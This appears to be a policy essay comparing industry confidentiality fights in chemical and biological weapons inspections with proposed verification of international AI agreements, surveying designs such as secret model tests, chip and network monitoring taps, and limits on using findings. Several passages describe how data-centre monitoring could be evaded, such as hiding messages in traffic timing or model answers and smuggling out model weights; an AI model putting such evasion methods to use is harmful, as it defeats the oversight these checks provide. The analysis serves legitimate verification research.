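Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made the strongest technical case against the treaty. In an early American experiment, researchers collected soil and water near buildings where workers made rocket propellant. Although they took nothing from inside, their analysis revealed classified ingredients, and usually whether the propellant was for long-range or battlefield missiles. In a trial at an industrial plant, samples from outside revealed the product and some details of how the company made it. Bailey argued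 that covering equipment would not help if an inspector could secretly pick up a sample with a handkerchief or a hollow pen.

Her evidence shows that inspections could leak secrets, but it doesn't show that they often would. Many of the techniques in the propellant experiments would not have been used in a normal inspection, and the treaty's rules were meant to limit which substances inspectors could look for. But the industrial trial used standard equipment. Will Carpenter, who had represented the CMA in the negotiations, said in 1989 that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber told Helms that the final text had solved the problem. Most of the industry may also have decided that the losses were worth it.

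### What drug companies would accept

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspections. From 1995, its members tried to negotiate a protocol that would add declarations, visits and investigations. The protocol would have covered many pharmaceutical and biotechnology plants, because equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main American drug industry group, publicly argued that weapons inspectors should presume companies innocent. It worried about losing business information, new costs, and damage to a company's reputation if the public learned that inspectors had visited. In August 2000, members of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) set out their common ground. According to Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues in *Implementing the Biological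 Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, both groups supported annual declarations from plants that could make weapons, and investigations when there was evidence of a violation. They disagreed about routine visits without such evidence. FAS considered these essential, but PhRMA thought they weren't worth the risk to companies' secrets and reputations.

PhRMA also wanted companies to have more control than the chemical treaty had given them. Site managers, not government officials, would decide what inspectors could see at private plants. The government would need a company's approval before submitting a declaration about its facilities, and companies could comment on proposed inspectors. Everyone who took part in a visit would sign a confidentiality agreement. FAS also supported these conditions, partly because a plant's managers know what is secret and how they might answer an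 inspector's question without revealing it.

Such an arrangement would reduce the risk of officials revealing something they didn't understand. But it would also give the decision to the party with the most to lose from disclosure, and a foreign government could reasonably ask what would stop a manager from claiming confidentiality to hide a weapon. To address this, the proposal relied partly on the protocol, which would require a state that restricted access to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

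Biological secrets can also be unusually easy to steal. A bill then before Congress, described in Klotz and colleagues' article, noted that a single strain of bacteria could represent much of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Bacteria can multiply by themselves, so a thief who takes a sample doesn't have to work out how to make more, as they would with a chemical.

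### Why the United States rejected the biological protocol

Ambassador Donald Mahley announced on 25 July 2001 that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. In his speech, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said the draft would not help detect cheating but would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He also objected to proposals that would weaken export controls, and he doubted that the Senate would ratify the text.

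Mahley's doubts about detection began with the number of relevant sites. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands, and that they changed often. Dangerous chemicals require recognisable plants, so an undeclared plant is suspicious, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be used for weapons. The Commerce Department expected about 40 routine inspections of American chemical plants a year. About 140 firms had detailed reporting duties, so if each had one plant, inspectors could visit them all in roughly three and a half years. At the same pace, 10,000 biological sites would take 250 years.

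Mahley said that even a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of a product's market and its potential profit, and that the ordinary layout of the equipment could show why one company was more efficient than another. A firm could cover sensitive items, but it could never be sure what inspectors had inferred from what they could still see, and covering too much might look suspicious. A competitor or hostile government could then make a false accusation that the firm could disprove only by revealing its secrets.

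Biodefence, which protects soldiers and civilians from biological attack, raised a similar problem for the state. Mahley said the United States had the most extensive programme of any country that had described one in the talks, and so had more to lose. The draft let states leave some of this work undeclared, which he thought a cheater could exploit. But declarations broad enough to close that gap, he said, would make the risk to American secrets "truly unbearable". Mahley was claiming that no level of openness would be both informative and safe, which is the transparency-security tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman describe.

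Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims responded the next month with *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol: A Huge Mistake Based on Illogical Assessments* (2001). They defended the protocol as a package of declarations, visits and investigations that would build confidence over time. On that view, Mahley was wrong to judge it by whether a visit to a randomly chosen site would catch a cheater. A state might still hesitate to run a secret programme if it had to keep its declarations consistent for years and explain any discrepancies.

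The critics also have a good reply to the claim about business secrets. The draft's access rules closely resembled those of the chemical treaty, which the United States had already accepted. According to Klotz and colleagues, states could take any measures they thought necessary to protect confidentiality, and inspectors had to respect them. These protections weaken the claim that visits would have exposed a company's most important secrets. But they support Mahley's other complaint, because a government that controls what inspectors see can hide a weapons programme from them.

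Kenneth Ward defended the American decision in *The BWC Protocol: Mandate for Failure* (2004). He blamed the task that governments had given the negotiators, not just the details of their draft. This is a stronger defence than the argument from secrecy, because if inspections based on the chemical model can't separate peaceful biology from weapons work, better confidentiality rules would not fix them. But members ended up with no inspections at all, and Ward's argument doesn't show that this was better for them.

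Business secrecy was probably not the decisive reason for the rejection. PhRMA had accepted declarations and investigations a year earlier, so if companies' secrets had been the main obstacle, the United States could have pressed for a protocol without routine visits. Mahley instead said that no change to the text would make it work. The export-control dispute also looks secondary, since the United States could have refused to dismantle existing controls and still supported inspections.

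There is better evidence that biodefence mattered. In September 2001, The New York Times reported that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects. In one, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Another assembled a small germ factory from equipment available on the open market. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal, but they would have been awkward to explain to foreign inspectors. The timing doesn't prove that the projects caused the rejection, and Mahley's public statement can't show how officials weighed their reasons in private. His doubts about detection may have been enough on their own to lead to the rejection.

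Negotiators did not agree that business secrets deserved protection. Mahley quoted another delegation as saying that confidential business information "is the concern of only a few advanced countries". That delegation accepted that all countries had national security secrets, but wanted to delete every reference to confidential business information from the treaty. A country with few drug companies had little to gain from protecting such companies' secrets, and perhaps something to gain from seeing how they worked.

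### Why the outcomes differed

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states feared | Unequal treatment; spread of enrichment technology | Exposure of military sites | Exposure of biodefence work |
| What firms feared | Theft of reactor and fuel technology | Loss of process details; cost | Loss of strains and processes; damaged reputations |
| Who spoke for industry | Mostly governments and state-funded laboratories | Trade associations that helped draft the rules | Trade associations, as advisers and critics |
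| What the text gave states | Weapons plants of nuclear-weapon states stay closed | Managed access; control over labels | Wide control over access |
| What the text gave firms | Minimum disclosure; boundaries around secret steps | Site agreements; exemptions | Access limits similar to the chemical treaty's |
| Result | In force | In force | Abandoned after the US rejection |

Early consultation seems to have helped the chemical treaty, but it can't be the whole explanation, because drug companies also advised negotiators during the talks on the biological protocol. PhRMA supported ratification of the chemical treaty, according to the White House's fact sheet, but resisted part of the biological protocol's inspection regime. This suggests that the details of the inspections mattered as well as the industry's general attitude to arms control.

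Reputation gave the chemical and drug industries different incentives. Chemical companies had been linked to Agent Orange and to the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Cooperation could make them look more responsible. Drug companies had no comparable history with weapons, and they thought a visit from weapons inspectors could make an innocent firm look guilty.

How visible a secret is to inspectors also explains some of the differences within industries. A nuclear inspector can measure uranium before and after a secret step, and a centrifuge inspector can check pipes without opening a machine. A commodity chemical plant has fewer secrets to reveal. Dixie's batches and a drug company's production line were harder cases because what an inspector needed to examine was close to what the firm wanted to hide.

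State and business objections reinforced each other most strongly in the biological talks. In the nuclear case, Johnson's offer let the United States exclude its military plants without exempting its commercial ones. In the chemical case, companies and defence officials shared many worries, but the trade associations still gave senators a reason to support ratification. In the biological talks, both the drug industry and the biodefence programme wanted limits on access. Those limits made cheating harder to detect, which strengthened the case for rejecting the protocol. Mahley acknowledged that the draft included several biodefence provisions that the United States had demanded, and then argued that the gaps in its declarations would help a cheater.

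### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI has far fewer leading developers than the chemical industry has manufacturers, so negotiators could meet every important company, and inspectors could visit every large site more often than Mahley thought possible in biology. But one company's refusal would also matter more. The CMA could support the chemical treaty even if a few of its roughly 190 members objected, whereas an AI agreement could lose much of its value if one of three leading developers refused to cooperate.

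Published totals also reveal more about each company when few companies contribute to them. Reporting a country's total production under the chemical treaty can protect firms because hundreds of them may contribute to it. If a country has only two AI developers and publishes their combined computing use, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With three developers, each can still learn the combined figure for its two rivals.

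AI secrets are easier to copy than most of the secrets in the earlier cases. A competitor that learned Dixie's reaction temperature would still need a plant, raw materials and skilled workers, whereas stolen model weights are already a finished product. A valuable bacterial strain is a closer comparison, but a thief still has to carry it away and keep it alive. IAEA inspectors have a good record on confidentiality, but this gives only limited reassurance about inspectors with access to an AI developer's files, because losing that information could happen faster and do more damage.

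A visit to a data centre may reveal less than a visit to a chemical plant, because watching the chips doesn't show what they are computing. The danger comes from logs, code and connections to the machines, which the older rules about inspectors' routes and covering equipment only partly address. Any AI version of managed access would have to control what inspectors can query and copy as well as where they can walk.

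Finally, AI changes much faster than these negotiations moved. Governments spent three years on the centrifuge arrangement alone, and the biological talks lasted six and a half years before they failed. Many training methods would lose their competitive value much sooner. This might make companies more willing to let inspectors see old methods, but it could also leave inspectors enforcing rules about techniques nobody uses any more. The OPCW's five-year secrecy rule for former inspectors would last longer than many training methods need, but not long enough to protect the layout of a data centre.

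## Which verification designs protect both kinds of secret?

At least six designs could protect secrets during AI inspections. Negotiators could combine several of them, but none protects everything that states and companies want to hide. The two that would reveal the least to inspectors depend on technology that nobody has yet proven at scale.

### Exempting military sites

The simplest way to protect an army's workloads is to keep inspectors out of the buildings where they run, much as the nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons plants closed. Inspectors would then learn nothing about the workloads or the layout of those buildings. But an enemy who saw the list of exempt sites would learn which data centres matter most to the army. If the state kept the list secret, inspectors could not tell an exempt site from an illegal one.

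An exemption also makes it easier for a state to hide violations. Suppose a state has a million AI chips and exempts 5% of them. If a leading model takes 100,000 chips 90 days to train, the 50,000 exempt chips could train one in about 180 days. A ban on research would be even easier to evade. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithms in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took less computing power to develop than a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips provides.

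Harack and colleagues consider a verification system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a state's hardware. They conclude that the danger of the other 20% depends on what the agreement is for. A gap that size might be tolerable in an agreement to slow the general growth of AI, but not in one to stop anyone from building a particular kind of dangerous model.

Exempting military sites does little to protect most companies' secrets, because their commercial sites stay open to inspection. It could also distort competition, because a developer with defence contracts might move its most secret research into an exempt building while its competitors could not.

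A less risky option is to hide a site's location but not its activity. Harack and colleagues recommend research into data centres built in shipping containers. Inspectors would check a container and fit it with monitoring equipment, and the state would then move it to a secret location. This would protect the chips from air strikes without exempting them from the rules, but only if the equipment could monitor the chips without revealing where they were.

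### Checks by a national authority

A national authority could inspect companies itself and tell other states only whether those companies comply. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification and point to similar arrangements in civil aviation, shipping and finance. In one version, an international organisation judges whether each state has put the agreed rules into its own law. In another, states send experts to review each other's compliance, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules against money laundering.

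This design suits a developer that mainly fears foreign competitors, since its training recipe never leaves the country. It also keeps foreigners away from military workloads. But, as with American chemical inspections, the developer's own government may learn a lot and have to share it with other agencies. A developer under investigation could already have given its incident records to the investigators' colleagues.

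The other states' problem is that the authority works for the government they suspect of cheating. Harack and colleagues expect Verifiers to prefer direct checks for this reason, and Provers to prefer indirect ones. An international inspectorate could repeat a random sample of the authority's checks. If it repeated 10%, a state that falsified 20 reports would have about an 88% chance of being caught. A state that falsified only one report, to hide one important project, would have a 10% chance.

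*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns of both "lax self-policing" and "overreach by foreign authorities". For searches of property and computers, it suggests requiring approval from an international judge whom the host country has agreed to appoint. The judge could stop foreign inspectors from searching for commercial secrets, but would have to see enough evidence to know whether a search was justified.

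### Secret tests in a jointly checked data centre

Harack and colleagues describe a way to test a model without letting the Verifier see it. Suppose an agreement bans the release of any model that scores above a set limit on a test of hacking skills. The developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and the Verifier doesn't want to reveal its questions, because the developer could train the model to fail them. The test would work as follows:

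1. Both sides inspect the hardware in the developer's data centre and in another data centre on neutral ground. They then monitor both sites for tampering.
2. While the developer's machines train the model, they produce cryptographic commitments. These are short codes calculated from the data, the training program and the model. Nobody can work out the original material from the codes, but if the developer later substitutes different material, the codes won't match.
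3. The Verifier receives the codes, and the developer keeps everything else.
4. When a test is due, the developer sends the encrypted model to the neutral data centre and the Verifier sends its encrypted questions. Both sides review the testing program beforehand to make sure that it will not leak their secrets.
5. The machines confirm that the model matches the codes, run the test, release the agreed result to both sides and delete the model.

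The neutral data centre relies on confidential computing, a set of chip features that hide data while a program is using it, even from the machine's operator.

The agreement would have to limit the number of tests as well as what each one reports, because 20 yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among about a million. A Verifier that could ask anything could gradually work out the size of a model or the proportions of its training data.

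Even one answer can reveal part of a secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that an AI system read a developer's code and report only violations to the inspectors. Its example report begins "this code implements a novel training algorithm". A competitor that saw this would learn that there was a new algorithm worth looking for, even though the report didn't describe how it worked.

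For questions that may need human judgement, Harack and colleagues suggest letting assessors examine selected material in the neutral data centre and report only a yes or no for each judgement. Because assessors would remember what they saw, they also consider banning them from working for AI companies or governments for some years afterwards, or even making them live in isolation, which they think would be unworkable in most cases. A temporary ban, like the chemical inspectorate's five-year secrecy rule, would suit training methods better than lasting military secrets.

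Parts of this system already exist. Nvidia's H100 chips have confidential computing features, and Harack and colleagues think work on building a neutral data centre could plausibly start immediately. However, they report security problems with no publicly known robust solution. In 2025 they wrote that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong hacking capabilities. Someone with physical access to the machines might also be able to defeat confidential computing.

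The chips themselves may be untrustworthy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites an April 2026 survey of techniques for checking that nobody has hidden a weakness in a chip during design or manufacture. The survey found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

On its own, Harack and colleagues' system also can't verify work that relies on outside tools such as the internet. This gap is serious because many AI agents now search websites and run other companies' software. A small pilot that tests models in isolation seems feasible, but governments could not yet depend on the system for a major treaty.

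In the meantime, human evaluators could examine sensitive files under supervision. In a November 2026 paper on independent evaluators in the United States, Kalkar and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements and "data vaults" that restrict copying and storage. Evaluators would first pass security checks and submit a plan stating what evidence they needed, where they would see it and for how long. A supervisory body would decide whether the request was proportionate. Evaluators who mishandled secrets could lose their licence and face legal penalties.

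Kalkar and colleagues would not let companies use these protections to withhold necessary evidence or suppress important findings. They still list the protection of proprietary information as a subject for further research. Their proposal also assumes that evaluators work under one country's laws, and a foreign inspector who went home with a secret would be harder to punish.

### Monitoring devices on chips and cables

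Inspectors need to know what a data centre has been doing between tests. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that use technology and three that depend on people. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it collects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Traces of what each chip has run | Chip suppliers may be untrustworthy; some older chips may need replacing |
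| Network taps | Data that chips send to each other | Both sides must be able to trust the taps |
| Sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | An operator might disguise its workload |
| Whistleblowers | What staff decide to report | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff members' answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | What spies, hacking and interception reveal | Third parties can't easily check it |

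The layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, but they give negotiators the least control over which secrets come out. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed when they released it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, from June 2026, proposes a network tap for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would first remove features of the traffic that the operator could use to hide messages, such as its exact timing. It would then calculate a hash for each batch of traffic and send only the hashes to the Verifier. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre between two cables, would give the operator a copy of this signal to confirm that nothing else was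 being sent.

The operator would store the traffic itself. Later, the Verifier would choose some hashes, and the operator would have to send the corresponding data to a separate secure facility. Machines there would confirm that the data matches the hashes, rerun the work and check whether it followed the rules, so no inspector would read the data directly.

The Verifier wouldn't have to check everything. If the operator has misreported a fraction $p$ of its records and the Verifier checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

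$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total amount of traffic, so a large data centre would not necessarily need more checks than a small one.

Each side could use optical splitters to watch what the other's equipment was sending, without being able to interfere, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. This avoids the problem of hidden weaknesses in chips for the monitoring device, but not for the data centre it monitors.

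Nobody has yet shown that the device works in practice. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. The researchers argue that faster equipment already exists for each part, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

Even a working device would not directly detect forbidden computing inside the building. It would make the results hard to get out, but only if inspectors could rule out hidden transmitters and other connections. The operator might also hide information in a model's ordinary answers to customers. The researchers consider this the largest remaining gap, and estimate that in the worst case the operator of a large data centre could smuggle out an entire model within days.

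A commercial developer might accept the device because the Verifier could not read its training recipe. An army might still object, because a random check could select any of its traffic, which it would then have to send to a facility it did not fully control.

### Is protection for armies good enough for companies?

Harack and colleagues expect that protection good enough for armies will usually be good enough for companies. This is convincing where a company fears that inspectors will learn its training recipe. A system that keeps military plans from a foreign intelligence service should also keep an algorithm from a rival firm, which usually has fewer resources and more to lose if caught.

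The case for secret tests is much weaker where a company fears being sued, because the tests hide everything except the result, and the result can be the damaging fact. Suppose a test shows that a model exceeded the agreed limit on hacking skills in March, and the company kept selling it until May. If the model helped someone attack a hospital in April, the test result and its date would be enough for the hospital to start a lawsuit, even without the weights or the recipe.

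Under the formula for disclosure risk, better secrecy can leave a company worse off. Suppose the harm would be 90 if a rival learned the recipe and 80 if a court learned of a failed test, and the model has a 10% chance of failing.

| Arrangement | Chance that a rival gets the recipe | Chance that a court learns of a failure | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspection, confidential report | 5% | 5% | 4.5 + 0.4 = 4.9 |
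| Secret test, published result | 0.1% | 100% | 0.09 + 8 = 8.09 |
| Secret test, restricted result | 0.1% | 5% | 0.09 + 0.4 = 0.49 |

The secret test almost eliminates the risk to the recipe, but the company's total risk still rises from 4.9 to 8.09 if the inspectorate publishes the result. That total falls sharply only if the agreement also restricts disclosure of the result.

Monitoring could also create new evidence. Under the June 2026 proposal, an operator would have to keep its traffic, including customers' questions and the model's answers, for as long as the agreement required. Lawyers would want to see this archive, and the Verifier's hashes would help them prove that nobody had altered it. In 2025 a judge hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. A treaty could require similar archives at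 every large data centre.

Military-grade secrecy also may not protect a company from its own government. Harack and colleagues treat the state as the Prover, so a national authority might hold the keys to the company's encrypted data. The company could hold a key itself, so nobody could read the data without its help, but its government might pass a law forcing it to cooperate. If the same system also proved compliance with domestic law, as Harack and colleagues suggest, the regulator would get a reliable way to investigate the company.

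### Limits on how findings may be used

A legal limit on how inspection findings are used could address these fears where technology can't. The agreement would require each member to pass a law barring the use of findings in lawsuits, unrelated enforcement and government purchasing. For example, a court could not accept an inspector's report as evidence in a copyright case, and a defence ministry could not use what an inspection revealed about a company's costs to demand a lower price.

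American aviation law offers a partial precedent. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although courts can still use factual reports by the board's investigators. The rule lets the board say what it thinks caused a crash without deciding who should pay. An AI inspectorate could similarly judge compliance without deciding legal blame.

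The main objection is that limits on use could shield wrongdoing. If a company's negligence hurts people, the victims have a strong claim to know what inspectors found. A company might even give inspectors every damaging document it had, then argue that courts could no longer see them.

A narrower rule could prevent this by protecting only the inspectors' reports and copies. The hospital could still demand the company's original records, as it could have done without an inspection. The company would still face some risk, because the hospital's lawyers could learn from a leaked report exactly which records to ask for. A stricter rule could also bar evidence that lawyers found with the help of a report, but courts would have to decide how the lawyers had learned of each document. Companies would have a reason to claim that the inspection had led to every document.

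Kalkar and colleagues would not accept a complete ban. If an evaluation shows that a company must fix something, they would give the relevant regulator or court the full report and record, under the same security rules that apply to evaluators. This makes sense for domestic safety evaluations, whose purpose is to correct problems, but it would bring back much of the legal risk that limits on use are meant to remove.

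According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has proposed a different kind of limit in a draft bill it floated to Congress. The bill suggests that the government act on an evaluation only if it finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This threshold would protect developers from most government action, but officials might have to ignore evidence that a model could kill 20 people.

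Limits on how findings can be used should also apply to favourable ones. Kalkar and colleagues report that under a 2026 Connecticut law, companies that pass an independent evaluation can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If a company could show a court its good results while keeping the bad ones out, it would mislead the court, so a fairer rule would admit both or neither.

Exceptions for immediate danger and serious crimes would partly answer the objection about wrongdoing, though each exception would make companies less willing to cooperate. The ban on using findings in procurement is easier to defend, because governments would lose only a bargaining advantage that private customers don't have. The hardest cases are incidents that have already injured someone, where confidentiality for the company directly disadvantages the victim.

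No legal limit can make people forget what they have learned. Customers may leave a company after a leak even if no court can use the leaked report, and countries outside the agreement could still allow it as evidence. A company would also have to trust its government not to repeal the limit later.

### Letting the inspected party choose

If two checks catch cheating equally well, the inspected party could choose the one that reveals less of what it wants to hide. A developer could then choose a chip count, and the operator of a military data centre could choose a code review, without anyone having to decide which secret is more valuable.

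Letting the inspected party choose between two checks works only if both are equally good at detecting each kind of cheating. Suppose a code review has a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden training method and a 30% chance of detecting undeclared chips, while these chances are reversed for a site inspection. If both violations are equally likely, each check catches 60% of them on average. But a cheater using the forbidden training method will choose the site inspection and have only a 30% chance of being caught.

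To prevent this, the Verifier could overrule the choice at random. If it did so a quarter of the time, the chance of catching the cheater would rise to

$$0.75\times 0.3+0.25\times 0.9=0.45$$

The inspected party would then have to accept that it might face the check it most wanted to avoid. Requiring it to choose years in advance would help less, because a patient cheater could plan its violation around the choice.

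Baker and colleagues' six layers are largely independent, so they could eventually offer a choice of such checks. But nobody can yet show that any two are equally strong. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well the layers that depend on people work, and the technical layers still need testing.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend arbitration, which is workable for now. The inspected party proposes an alternative to a requested check, and an arbitrator decides whether it is adequate. They cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets online platforms propose other data or other means of access when researchers ask for sensitive information. Judging an alternative is easier than ranking every check in advance, but the arbitrator would need to understand both AI and the secrets at stake.

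The state and the company might still want different checks at a site they share. The agreement could let the company choose at purely commercial sites and the state at military ones, but it would need another rule for shared sites. These choices also give away information. A developer that always refuses code reviews, even when the alternatives cost it more, signals to competitors that its code is probably worth stealing.

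### What each design protects

The table assumes that each design works as intended and that negotiators use it alone.

| Design | State secrets it protects | Company secrets it protects | What it leaves exposed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt military sites | Military workloads and site layouts | Work inside exempt sites only | Commercial sites; the agreement itself, to hidden work | Available now |
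| National authority | Military workloads and locations, from foreign inspectors | Training recipe and data, from foreign rivals | Company records, to the home government; other states, to false reports | Available now, if other states trust it |
| Secret tests | Contents of military models | Weights, recipe and data, from inspectors | Damaging results; work that uses outside tools | Pilot possible; security problems unsolved |
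| Monitoring devices | Contents of workloads, but not site locations | Recipe and customer data, from inspectors | Stored records, to courts; hidden computing inside the site | Research stage; no hardware demonstration of the June 2026 design |
| Limits on use | Very little, since enemies can ignore them | Incident records, data sources and costs, from courts and officials | Secrets that reach rivals; victims' access to evidence | Needs new laws; aviation offers a partial precedent |
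| Choice of checks | Whatever the state most wants to hide, if it chooses | Whatever the company most wants to hide, if it chooses | The other party's secrets at shared sites; gaps between unequal checks | Arbitration possible now; equal strength unproven |
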